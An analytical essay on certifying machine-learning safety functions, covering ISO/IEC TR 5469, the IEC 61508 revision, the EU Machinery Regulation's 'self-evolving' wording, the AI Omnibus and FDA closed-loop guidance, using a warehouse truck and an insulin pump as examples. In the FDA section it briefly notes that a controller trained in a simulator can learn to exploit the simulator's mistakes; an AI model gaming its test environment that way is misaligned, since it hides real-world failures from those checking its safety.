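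In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute criticised a draft of the scheme. They objected that the classes depended solely on compliance with functional safety standards, and not on the features of the technology, even though the document was being written because those standards did not address AI. They also objected that the usage levels did not account for the risk from the whole system.

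The objection about classes is accurate but less serious than it sounds. An unchanged network can move from Class III to Class II because someone has published a way to verify it. This is arguably sensible for certification, since an assessor can rely only on methods that exist. A slow indoor truck and a fast metal press could both have a level A1, Class II detector despite posing different risks, but developers account for that difference separately when they set the SIL.

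### Where the warehouse truck fits

Suppose the truck's maker wants the camera network alone to trigger the brake. The network works inside the safety function and decides automatically, which puts it at level A1. It is frozen, so it meets the restriction on learning.

The maker then divides the software into elements. The camera driver, the arithmetic library and the code that turns a detection into a brake command can all go through IEC 61508 as Class I, but the weights cannot, because nobody can trace them to requirements or review them.

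That leaves Class II or Class III for the trained model, and the maker and the assessor have to judge which applies. The case for Class II is that the task is narrow, the correct answer for nearly every test image is obvious to a person, and the maker can restrict the truck to indoor aisles with trained staff. Class II would be much harder to defend for the same network in a public car park, where a child in a carnival costume could appear. If the assessor accepts Class II, the maker has to assemble and justify a set of requirements, but the scheme offers no recognised way to approve a Class III design.

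The maker could then change the design so that a laser scanner meets the SIL 2 target by itself and the network brakes for people the scanner misses, such as somebody leaning into the aisle above its beam. A note assigns level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. The network must also be unable to block the scanner's stop command. Strictly, there are no recognised methods for a Class III network at level C either, but the maker can now argue that the truck would be safe enough without the network.

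The insulin pump is harder to classify, because the usage levels assume that the safety function is separate from the work the machine does. If the pump has a conventional low-glucose cut-off, the dosing algorithm looks like level C, since poor dosing makes the cut-off act more often. But the algorithm can also harm a patient with doses that never trigger the cut-off, and the term "indirect effect" understates that harm.

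### Three stages, and the properties to look for

For a Class II component, the developer follows what TR 5469 calls the three-stage realisation principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise (which includes training), and processing new inputs into outputs. At each stage the developer goes through the same steps:

1. Choose the properties that the system ought to have.
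2. Break each property down into topics.
3. Select methods and techniques that address each topic.
4. Derive acceptance criteria from those methods.

An overall argument then has to connect the criteria to a general test of acceptable risk that does not depend on the technology. One such test, GAMAB (from its French initials), requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. Under this test, the truck's maker would have to compare its network with a laser scanner.

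In the data stage, the maker might want images covering the ways a person could appear to the truck. Five postures, six types of clothing, four light levels and five distances make 600 combinations, and the maker could require 500 labelled images of each, or 300,000 in all. In training, it might want the network to learn what people look like rather than what one warehouse looks like, so it could hold back all the images from several other warehouses and limit how far accuracy may fall on them. In operation, it might require the truck to slow down within half a second when the camera's images no longer resemble the training data. None of these figures comes from TR 5469, which leaves such choices to the developer.

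The properties come from Clause 8's survey of the research literature, and developers select those that matter for their product. The survey covers the degree of automation, transparency and explainability, the complexity of the surroundings and vagueness of the specification, resistance to manipulated inputs, hardware faults, and the maturity of the technology. According to Clause 8, human supervision and mature technology can both add risk, contrary to common assumptions. A supervisor might take over from a vehicle that is driving slowly because of black ice the person has not noticed, and people stop watching for problems when a technology is mature.

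Changes in the surroundings need particular attention when a model is frozen. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, perhaps because of winter light or a replacement camera. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. The drafters give the example of a model that judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine that somebody later speeds up. If a warehouse raised its trucks' top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, the braking distance would grow by nearly 80%. A network trained to flag people within the old distance would then flag them too late, even though its weights and the images had not changed.

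### Could an assessor verify a network with TR 5469?

The drafters describe two approaches to verification. Developers can try to extract an understandable account of what the trained model does, which the drafters consider harder in general, or they can judge the model indirectly from how they built and tested it. Most of the detail concerns the indirect approach. It includes four criteria for the test data, each linked to the hazard analysis:

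- Every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis has corresponding data.
- The data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
- For each such situation, the data are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely.
- Results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group.

The criteria on scenarios and variations would be useful to an assessor. With the truck's hazard analysis and its table of 600 combinations, a competent person can look for gaps and report a clear finding, such as "no images of crouching workers in dim light". Complete coverage of the system's states is unattainable, as is full structural test coverage of a network, so the assessor has to accept less, and the text gives no indication of how much less. The stability criterion also lacks a figure for how much a result may vary.

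TR 5469 is more definite about the amount of data. For human detection, it recommends that developers use a large test database and derive its size from the target failure rate and a confidence interval. The truck may miss at most one encounter in ten million, so showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million encounters without a miss, by the rule of three (three divided by the failure rate). Spread evenly over the 600 combinations, that is 50,000 encounters each. The method is sound, but it has the same difficulties as counting failure-free hours. TR 5469 can therefore help an assessor decide what to ask, but it seldom provides criteria for judging whether the answer is good enough.

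Ladkin's more basic criticism is of how TR 5469 describes an AI system. He quotes a passage in which a model holds knowledge about the world and an algorithm queries it, for instance to make a prediction. He compares this with an adaptive flight controller that NASA tested in the early 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter. Its neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces so that a pilot could still fly normally after damage. Such a controller issues commands that move the aircraft, and the movement changes the next sensor readings, without anything querying the controller for knowledge. The algorithm in the quoted passage resembles a software library with no safety role of its own, whereas the aircraft's safety depends heavily on the adaptive controller. Ladkin concludes that the architecture in TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control and that publishing the document will not make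 adaptive controllers safe to certify.

He seems to have worked from a draft. The published clause describes a model that computes outputs from inputs and parameters, with training supplying the parameters. Any learned controller has this form, *u = f(y, θ)*, and the output can be a command or a prediction. The published edition also defines "AI model", which he found undefined, but it still doesn't define "algorithm".

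His conclusion still holds, but for other reasons. The scheme excludes learning in use at levels A1 to C and, according to a note, the diagram of the three stages leaves out feedback loops in systems that change the real-world situation. That omission affects frozen controllers too, because each insulin dose changes the glucose readings that follow. A set of separate, correctly labelled readings therefore can't show how small errors build up overnight, and the pump's maker would need simulations and trials instead. TR 5469 has useful advice on checking a simulator against reality, but the four data criteria are of little use for a control loop.

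Ladkin also cites research by Ross Anderson's group, which found networks whose behaviour depended on the order of their training data. This is a problem for the indirect approach because two training runs with identical data and paperwork could produce detectors that miss different people. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the final weights as well as the process.

He proposes judging such systems by their precision, accuracy and traceability, and would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs in its operating range. Nobody can currently demonstrate that for camera images. He does not explain how to turn these criteria into the risk measures that functional safety standards use, which is what an assessor most needs to know.

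TR 5469's drafters can reasonably reply that a technical report cannot set pass marks, and that marks suitable for an indoor truck would be wrong for a crane. IEC 61508 does not require proof of a failure rate from ordinary software either. The draft of its next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim the target rate, even though nobody can in general quantify systematic failures. The drafters could say that they were gathering material for a similar arrangement. Even so, a Class II developer has no agreed requirements to meet until somebody writes them.

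### The successor specification and the third edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC has given that job to TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It has the same title as TR 5469 and is divided into three parts. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, it will set requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and for AI development tools. Developers are to use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal from the British standards body. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and ISO/IEC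 closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. No part appeared to have been published by early December 2026.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which national committees voted on between February and May 2025, depends on this work. It adopts the three classes as "software technology classes". The draft applies on its own to Class I software, but to Class II software only in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although a note allows the SIL concept to be used for hardware that runs software of any class. The truck's processor could therefore meet SIL 2 even if the network running on it did not qualify for any SIL.

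This is a change from the 2010 edition, whose one row on artificial intelligence concerned fault correction, and from the time of the KAN article, when the German experts reported that the revision made no provision for AI. But the draft's list of normative references, the documents whose content forms part of the requirements, does not include TS 22440. The scope of the software part, which BSI posted for comment, states that the part applies to Class I and then names Classes II and III, but the sentence breaks off without making clear whether the part applies to them too.

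According to IEC (2026), voting on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, with the project still in development. *Standards Development*, published by the 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The final text still includes a clarification on AI, but the IEC's summary of changes mentions no new methods for trained models and refers readers to external guidance. If the new edition appears before TS 22440, it may admit Class II software only on conditions that have not yet been published. Until both documents are available, the truck's maker has to write its own requirements based on TR 5469 and persuade an assessor to accept them.

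Carmakers already have a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). It sets requirements for conformity and explains how to apply ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, to AI development. A carmaker can therefore state which requirements it has met, and an assessor can check the statement. The drafters had the advantage of writing for one industry with one main safety standard. The maker of a warehouse truck may use the methods as supporting evidence, but because the truck is not a road vehicle, conformity with the specification would not establish SIL 2 for its brake.

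## What does the EU Machinery Regulation require of machines that learn?

The maker of the warehouse truck cannot wait for TS 22440 or the next edition of IEC 61508, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 whether or not suitable standards exist. The regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it, both in its list of products subject to special assessment procedures (Annex I) and in its essential requirements (Annex III). A maker whose network stopped learning before the sale therefore can't be sure which rules apply.

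### Which learned safety functions need a notified body?

Points 5 and 6 in Part A of Annex I are the two machine-learning categories, and products in them always need a notified body. Both apply only to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function. If person-detection software counts as self-evolving, point 5 covers it when a supplier sells it separately, and point 6 covers a truck whose maker has built in its own version.

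Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind, but "in respect only of those systems". *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), general guidance agreed by the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, confirms that the notified body assesses the embedded system and the maker remains responsible for assessing the rest of the machine. This division is awkward for a person detector, because whether it detects a person in time depends on the truck's speed and braking distance and the camera's height. An assessor who looked at the network alone could not tell whether it was good enough.

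This route does not apply to a learned controller with no safety function. If a network steers the truck and a conventional laser scanner stops it, neither point covers the steering, even if the network keeps learning in use. The maker itself assesses the steering, which must still meet Annex III, and an authority may later ask for proof.

Article 25(2) allows three procedures for Part A products, and type-examination of a specimen is the natural choice for a truck in series production. The maker gives one notified body its technical documentation and a specimen, and the body checks that they match. If the maker has followed harmonised standards, the body tests whether it applied them correctly. If the maker has used its own solutions, as it currently must for a neural network, the body tests directly whether those solutions meet the essential requirements. It then issues a certificate valid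 for up to five years, or refuses and gives detailed reasons.

According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the certificate's five years of validity run from the date of issue, even though nobody can use it before 20 January 2027. A maker who obtained one in January 2026 will therefore have about four years left when it becomes usable.

Examining a specimen works well for a frozen model because every truck carries an exact copy of the specimen's parameters, but an adaptive controller starts to differ from the specimen soon after delivery. Other makers may learn little from the first approvals, since a notified body needs the manufacturer's agreement to publish its evaluation report.

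### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the Regulation's requirements for machines that learn also cover a network that learned during development and then stopped. On this wide reading, the test is whether a system is capable of adapting through learning, regardless of when the learning took place. The requirements would therefore also cover a frozen controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses trial and reward. Intertek's main reason is that trained models are complex and hard to predict whether or not they continue to learn. Intertek adds that a frozen network can respond to patterns it has never encountered, and regards this as a form of evolved behaviour.

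Intertek's added argument is too broad. If responding to new inputs made behaviour self-evolving, nearly all control software would qualify. A controller *u = f(y, θ)* can produce a new output for a new measurement *y* even if its parameters *θ* never change. A conventional scanner program, for example, responds correctly to distances that nobody tested. Intertek also cites expert interpretations without naming any.

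On the narrow reading, only a controller that continues to learn in use is self-evolving, and the Regulation's wording mostly favours this reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties by which the Regulation identifies products for certification. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase would add nothing to "machine learning". Annex III also requires makers to consider hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that may arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That requirement makes little sense for behaviour that stopped evolving before the sale. The prefix "self" also fits a frozen model badly, because the developer runs the training and decides when it ends.

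The purpose of the rule better supports the wide reading. A lack of harmonised standards and uncertain assessment methods can justify listing a product in Part A, and both problems affect frozen networks as well as adaptive ones.

The narrow reading might also leave points 5 and 6 covering almost no products. Annex III prohibits changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules if they could create a hazard, and TR 5469 excludes learning in use from safety functions. Few makers would try to certify a person detector that retrains itself on the warehouse floor, and legislators presumably didn't create two categories for products that nobody could sell. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that some learning in use is harmless, such as a detector learning where the fixed shelving stands, within limits that never make it less sensitive to people. The word "partially" could refer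 to such limited learning.

The narrow reading seems the better interpretation of the text, but the argument from purpose is strong enough that a manufacturer would be taking a risk by relying on the narrow reading.

### What depends on the answer

The table compares the two readings for four versions of the truck's software.

| Software | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, developed in-house | Maker assesses it alone | Notified body |
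| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body, unless the maker follows harmonised standards that cover it fully | Notified body |
| Person detector that learns in use | Notified body | Notified body |
| Learned steering with no safety function | Maker assesses it alone | Maker assesses it alone |

The frozen detector that a supplier sells separately needs assessment by a notified body on either reading, at least for now. Point 15 of Part B covers protective devices that detect people, and there is not yet a harmonised AI standard that would let manufacturers assess these devices themselves. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a standards committee chairman asked whether makers of Part B products would be exempt from outside assessment if their standards were late. The Commission replied that this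 would not be legally possible.

The dispute therefore matters most to a truck maker that develops its own frozen detector. Point 6 explicitly covers embedded systems, whereas an industrial truck does not fall under Annex I merely because it contains a device for detecting people. On the narrow reading, this maker needs no notified body, although the same network would need one if the maker bought it from a supplier.

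The answer also affects which requirements the machine must meet, because several in Annex III apply only to self-evolving machines. It affects whether the detector is "high-risk" under the AI Act too. Article 6(1) of that Act requires both that the AI system be a safety component (or itself a regulated product) and that the product need third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, interpret the condition on third-party assessment broadly. They count safety components of products in either part of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as high-risk, even if the maker can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. But a truck that is in neither part would not meet the condition. On the narrow reading, then, the in-house detector would need no notified body and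 would fall outside both the special requirements in Annex III and the high-risk rules.

### Who could settle the dispute

The notified bodies set up a working group on points 5 and 6, and the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed two of its answers on 7 November 2025. One concerns the assessment of embedded systems alone, and the other concerns the notified bodies' role under the AI Act. Neither defines "self-evolving", and the Commission's draft guidelines don't use the term. As an example of a safety component, the guidelines give a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot, without distinguishing a frozen system from one that keeps learning.

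The Commission's guide to the Regulation is the most likely place for an answer. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running report by a firm that sells compliance software, tracks the guide's progress. The expert group decided in April 2026 that the guide should concentrate on cybersecurity and AI. On 5 November it endorsed four draft chapters, on protection against corruption, seating and restraint systems, vibration, and overhead power lines. It did not endorse the draft on AI safety functions, because the editorial group had not yet fully approved it. The Commission still planned to publish the complete guide by the end of 2026, weeks before the Regulation applies.

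Even a clear answer in the guide would not be binding. The Commission told the expert group that the guide would offer examples and good practice, and that binding interpretation was up to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can also amend Annex I itself, and it has been collecting accident data from member states for that purpose. While so few learned safety functions are in use, accident data will provide little evidence about them.

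Both sides have money at stake. Certifiers gain work from the wide reading, and Intertek's article appears beside an advertisement for its own AI assurance programme. The Regulation limits this conflict of interest within notified bodies, which may not provide consultancy that threatens their independence or tie assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments. But these rules don't prevent a certification company from arguing that more products need certification. Manufacturers have the opposite interest. IBF Solutions reports that four European industry associations, including FEM for materials-handling equipment, asked to postpone points 5 and 6. The AI Omnibus left both points and their starting date unchanged.

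If a maker assesses its own detector when it should have used a notified body, an authority can order it to correct the failure and, if the failure persists, take the truck off the market. Member states may also impose penalties. A maker that hires a notified body unnecessarily loses only time and a fee. However, Article 25(4) prescribes self-assessment for machines that are not in Annex I, so a notified body that took the narrow reading would have no basis for issuing an EU certificate. A cautious maker would have to find a body that took the wide reading, or settle for a private certificate with no special legal effect.

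### What Annex III requires of the machine

Annex III applies to every machine, whoever assesses it. Its section on control systems requires that errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". If the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet an objective, a general principle at the start of the annex requires it to design the machine to come as close as possible. Without that principle, the requirement on control logic, taken literally, would rule out any detector that ever misses a person in the truck's path. Annex III sets no acceptable failure rate, so a maker has to take a target such as SIL 2 or PL d from the standards and justify it through its risk assessment.

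Some of the general requirements apply easily to a neural network. The maker must identify software and data that are critical to compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption, which would include the detector's weights. Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions. A warehouse could push a dummy into the truck's path each morning. This would reveal a dirty lens or a failed brake, but would provide almost no evidence of whether the network misses one person in ten thousand.

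Other requirements apply to machines with self-evolving "behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. This wording is slightly broader than Annex I's because it doesn't mention machine learning. The requirements on evolution, movement and correction also apply whether or not the system has a safety function, so a steering network that keeps learning during operation doesn't need assessment by a notified body but must still meet these requirements.

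The risk assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. If a truck learns quicker routes, the maker has to consider where those routes might lead after a year, perhaps close to a packing station where people step backwards without looking. This requirement covers only intended evolution. If the truck learns something its maker never wanted, the general duty to identify hazards applies, but that duty is harder to apply to behaviour that nobody has imagined.

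The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The maker can enforce the movement space with ordinary code that stops a forklift at a boundary on a map, however the network behaves. The task is harder to enforce, because a forklift that pushes a stray pallet aside with its forks may be doing a job it wasn't assigned even though it stays in the correct aisle.

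Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decision-making, and the data must be kept for one year. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the record must be. If a truck's camera takes ten images a second around the clock, it takes about 315 million a year. Recording the time, the detector's output and the software version for each image, at 100 bytes per image, would take about 32 gigabytes. Keeping the images as well, at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 32 terabytes per truck. The smaller record shows that the network missed someone, but investigators would need the image to find out what it missed. Neither record explains why the network produced that output.

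The record's only purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This clause does not give an injured worker or a safety representative the right to see it.

**Correction at all times.** It must always be possible to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. An engineer might fix a conventional program by correcting a faulty line, but a network's developer may need weeks to collect new images, retrain the model and test it. A workable interpretation is that people must always be able to stop the truck, restrict it to a lower speed or restore an earlier version while the developer looks for a lasting solution, not that someone must be able to repair the network immediately.

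The same annex restricts changes during learning, requires a five-year log of safety software versions, and calls for suitable machines to communicate their planned actions to operators.

On the narrow reading, the four requirements above don't apply to a frozen detector. That makes sense for the requirement about intended evolution, since the network will not evolve, but much less for the record of decisions, because a frozen network's mistakes are just as hard to investigate as an adaptive one's. This is perhaps the best practical argument for the wide reading, though it is as much about what the law should require as about what it does require.

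### What goes into the technical file

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. A notified body examines this documentation before certification, and an authority may request it for at least ten years after the sale. The maker must include the risk assessment, the protective measures for each hazard, and the results of calculations and tests. A maker that has not used harmonised standards must also describe the other technical specifications it applied to meet each essential requirement. This is where the truck's maker would explain how it used TR 5469.

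One item especially relevant to learned controllers covers sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machines in which sensor data control safety-related operations. For these machines, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations, as well as the data and the development, testing and validation processes used. The item does not mention self-evolving behaviour, so it covers a frozen person detector on either reading.

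However, this item only requires a description and sets no standard of quality. A maker could truthfully report that it trained the detector on 20,000 images from one warehouse and tested it on 2,000 more from the same building. That description would satisfy the requirement even though it showed that the evidence was poor. Whether anyone acted on it would depend on who read the file. A notified body would read it before the sale, but if the maker assessed the truck itself, an authority might not ask for the file until after an accident.

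The list includes source code but doesn't explicitly include the weights or the training images. Authorities may also demand all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity. An authority could reasonably argue that this includes a copy of the trained model and enough data to test it.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards could turn these general requirements into methods and pass criteria. The European Commission requested them on 20 January 2025 in standardisation request M/605, which CEN and Cenelec accepted. According to the Commission's minutes, the request covers AI-powered safety features, and the Commission expects the machinery standards to build on general standards under the AI Act. The deadline for the high-priority standards was 20 January 2026, a year before the Regulation applies, and the request remains valid until 2034.

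On 11 April 2025, the CEN-Cenelec rapporteur for the sector told the expert group that he knew of no machinery committee trying to address AI specifically. He suggested this might be because few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. This is one person's account from twenty months ago, and a committee may have started since. But the deadline for high-priority work has passed, and in August 2026 EUROGIP still found no harmonised standard on AI under the Regulation.

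If the rapporteur's explanation is right, the delay could sustain itself, because committees write standards for products that their members already make, while manufacturers hesitate to develop learned safety functions that no standard covers. The machinery committees also depend on the AI Act standards, which are late too.

A legal dispute added to the delay. After the Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards in March 2024, CEN and Cenelec stopped offering standards for publication in the Official Journal because of copyright concerns. They resumed in October 2024 with purely European standards, but the problem persisted for standards shared with the international organisations, which include most of the general machinery standards. The Commission's September 2026 list included new editions of the main robot standards, so the problem has evidently eased.

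### How the AI Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

Until July 2026, the Machinery Regulation's predecessor was listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI would therefore have applied directly to learned safety components in machinery, alongside the machinery rules. The AI Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery to Section B, where those requirements do not apply directly. The provisions that still apply are mainly the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing, and final provisions that largely amend other laws. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that legislators received the machinery amendment at short notice and disagreed about it for a long time.

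The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission writes under a power granted by law, and Parliament or the member states' governments can block them. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must ensure that the relevant requirements of the AI Act "are reflected". Those requirements fall into five groups:

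- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17, on the maker's quality management system.
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs.
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale.
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

For the truck, the rules on training data would probably make the biggest difference. Annex III does not currently require training images to represent the people and conditions the truck will meet. A duty to report serious incidents could also give authorities their first systematic information about how learned safety functions fail. But the word "reflected" lets the Commission either copy the AI Act's wording or replace it with shorter requirements for machinery, as long as the level of protection stays consistent with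 the Act.

Until the delegated acts apply, makers may use the AI Act standards, and a high-risk system that meets them is presumed to conform with Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". During that time, however, Annex III has no requirements specifically for high-risk AI, so the presumption covers little. A maker could still use the standards as evidence that it met the general requirements.

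### Did the Omnibus create a legal gap?

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue that the Omnibus leaves manufacturers without an equivalent AI-specific regime until the delegated acts are ready. They say AI Act standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot replace the law". They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, the driver stops just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

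The dates only partly support them. The high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all such products, including those that stayed in Section A. Machinery makers would therefore have had no directly applicable high-risk requirements before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about eighteen months without these requirements because of the general postponement, not because of the move to Section B.

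The move did remove a safeguard against further delay. Under Section A, the requirements would have taken effect on the set date without action by the Commission. Under Section B, machinery makers will face no high-risk requirements until the Commission writes them and Parliament and the governments let them pass. The Omnibus sets a deadline but contains no fallback if the Commission misses it. Given how late the standards are, the unions have good reason to ask for a timetable.

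Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation currently has no obligations equivalent to the AI Act's on matters such as data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. This is overstated for cybersecurity, since Annex III requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. It is largely right about training data and bias, which the Regulation covers only through the description in the technical file. Makers must have procedures to keep series production in conformity, but these are much less specific than a quality management system for AI.

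The point about standards holds up well. The interim presumption helps a maker who chooses to follow an AI Act standard, but a maker could ignore every such standard without breaking any rule, provided its truck met Annex III as currently written.

The list of requirements for the delegated acts also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. One of these duties requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The Machinery Regulation mainly regulates the companies that make and sell machines, so it would be an unusual place for a duty on employers. Employers must still follow national and EU law on health and safety at work, but this AI-specific duty does not automatically apply to machinery.

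Manufacturers defended the move as a way to avoid double regulation. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, argued that existing law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI, and that legislators could therefore simplify the rules without creating loopholes (PlasticPortal, *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*).

The Omnibus gives this argument mixed support. Recital 42 says that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps", and the two do overlap on risk assessment, documentation and logging. But recital 37 says the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and cites provisions that let makers combine the two sets of procedures. Makers also might not have needed two notified bodies. Before the Omnibus, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had agreed that a machinery body could check the AI Act's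 high-risk requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act, if it met certain conditions on independence and competence.

Makers faced the burden of two laws with different definitions, two sets of standards and possibly two authorities. The Omnibus reduces that burden but doesn't remove it, because a maker still has to use the AI Act to find out whether its system is high-risk and then look in the Machinery Regulation for the requirements. During the negotiations, VDMA itself warned that a halfway solution might create more confusion than it removed, and recommended keeping the original provisions unless legislators could agree on a substantial simplification.

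The high-risk rules may not cover a machine like the forklift, though both sides tend to assume they would. If the forklift's maker developed the braking network in-house and froze it before sale, the narrow reading of "self-evolving" would leave the forklift outside Annex I. The network would then probably not be high-risk under either the old arrangement or the new one. Even a delegated act that copied every requirement on the list would not apply to it, and Annex III would not require the maker to keep the record that Ståhl and Romani found missing.

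## What evidence has the FDA accepted for devices that adjust treatment automatically?

The insulin pump will sometimes harm the person it treats, since too much insulin and too little are both dangerous. The FDA therefore has to decide whether the pump's benefits justify that harm, whereas the maker of the warehouse truck has to show that its machine will not injure people nearby. Much of the evidence for the pump comes from trials in patients.

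### Benefits, risks and valid scientific evidence

The FDA looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective (FDA, 2012). A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

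A manufacturer may send the FDA any evidence it likes, but the agency relies only on what it calls valid scientific evidence. This includes controlled trials, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. It excludes isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions, and reports without enough detail to evaluate, though the FDA may still use such material to identify a device of doubtful safety.

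A maker normally needs well-controlled studies to show that a device is effective. These studies compare patients who use the device with a suitable control group. Under the regulations, the test device should have a standardised design and performance. A frozen model meets this condition easily, but when a controller adapts to each patient, doses come to differ between participants and only the method of adaptation stays standard.

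A SIL limits dangerous failures however useful the machine is, whereas the FDA's test has no fixed limit. In one trial described below, people with type 1 diabetes who kept to their usual care had 10.8 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help) per 100 person-years. That is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly worse than the upper limit for SIL 1. The comparison is loose, because a SIL applies to failures of a function and these are injuries from a disease and its treatment. But it explains why the two systems use different tests. Nobody could sell a press that disabled each operator at this rate, about once every nine years, but a pump that halved the rate for these patients would be a considerable advance.

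This approach is weak because a good average can hide a minority of patients who do badly. If 300 people use a pump in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, then by the rule of three the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 1 in 100. It would probably miss a dosing network that behaved dangerously in one patient in 500.

### What the FDA recommends for closed-loop controllers

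The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance for makers of physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure a bodily variable and automatically adjust treatment to control that variable. These include insulin pumps, ventilators that set their own oxygen level, and anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity.

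The FDA asks makers to analyse hazards from the patient, the device and the user. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response changes with meals, illness and other drugs. Devices lose sensor signals or deliver less than the algorithm specified. Users come to trust the automation too much, and their skill at managing the treatment declines. A controller that works as intended can also create a hazard, because holding a variable steady may hide a deterioration that would otherwise have set off an alarm. For example, a pump might keep glucose near its target during an infection by delivering more and more insulin, and the patient would see only the good readings. The FDA therefore recommends showing users how much treatment the device has been delivering.

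It recommends fallback modes for failures, a log of what the device did, and dose limits that account for insulin the body has not yet responded to. If the maker relies on users to notice a problem and step in, it should test whether they do.

No trial can cover every combination of patient, meal and fault, so the FDA accepts computer simulation as a supplement to animal and clinical studies, and sometimes as an alternative. The maker has to show that the simulated patient is realistic enough for the purpose, partly by comparing its predictions with data not used to build it. The FDA also notes that the patient model used for evaluation will generally differ from the one used for design. This difference is important for a learned controller because a network trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and further tests in the same simulator would not reveal that.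 Hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real pump exchanges signals with a simulated body, can also reveal delays and mechanical limits.

The FDA recognises that engineers can derive a control algorithm from a mathematical model of the body, write it as rules taken from clinical guidelines, or train it with machine learning. It notes that these techniques differ in transparency, which affects how the result can be checked. For machine learning, it recommends that makers describe the model, the training process and how they divided the data, and explain how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. The FDA makes no other specific recommendations about machine learning in the guidance, but suggests that makers discuss the design and test plan with the agency before submitting.

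In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covering all medical devices that use AI. It recommends that makers explain how they collected and labelled their data, keep test data separate from development data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. FDA drafts are not for implementation, so until the agency issues a final version, makers can use this one only as an indication of what reviewers may ask. The advice on test data suits a controller less well than software that analyzes X-rays, because a controller's doses change the readings it later receives.

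### The supporting standards

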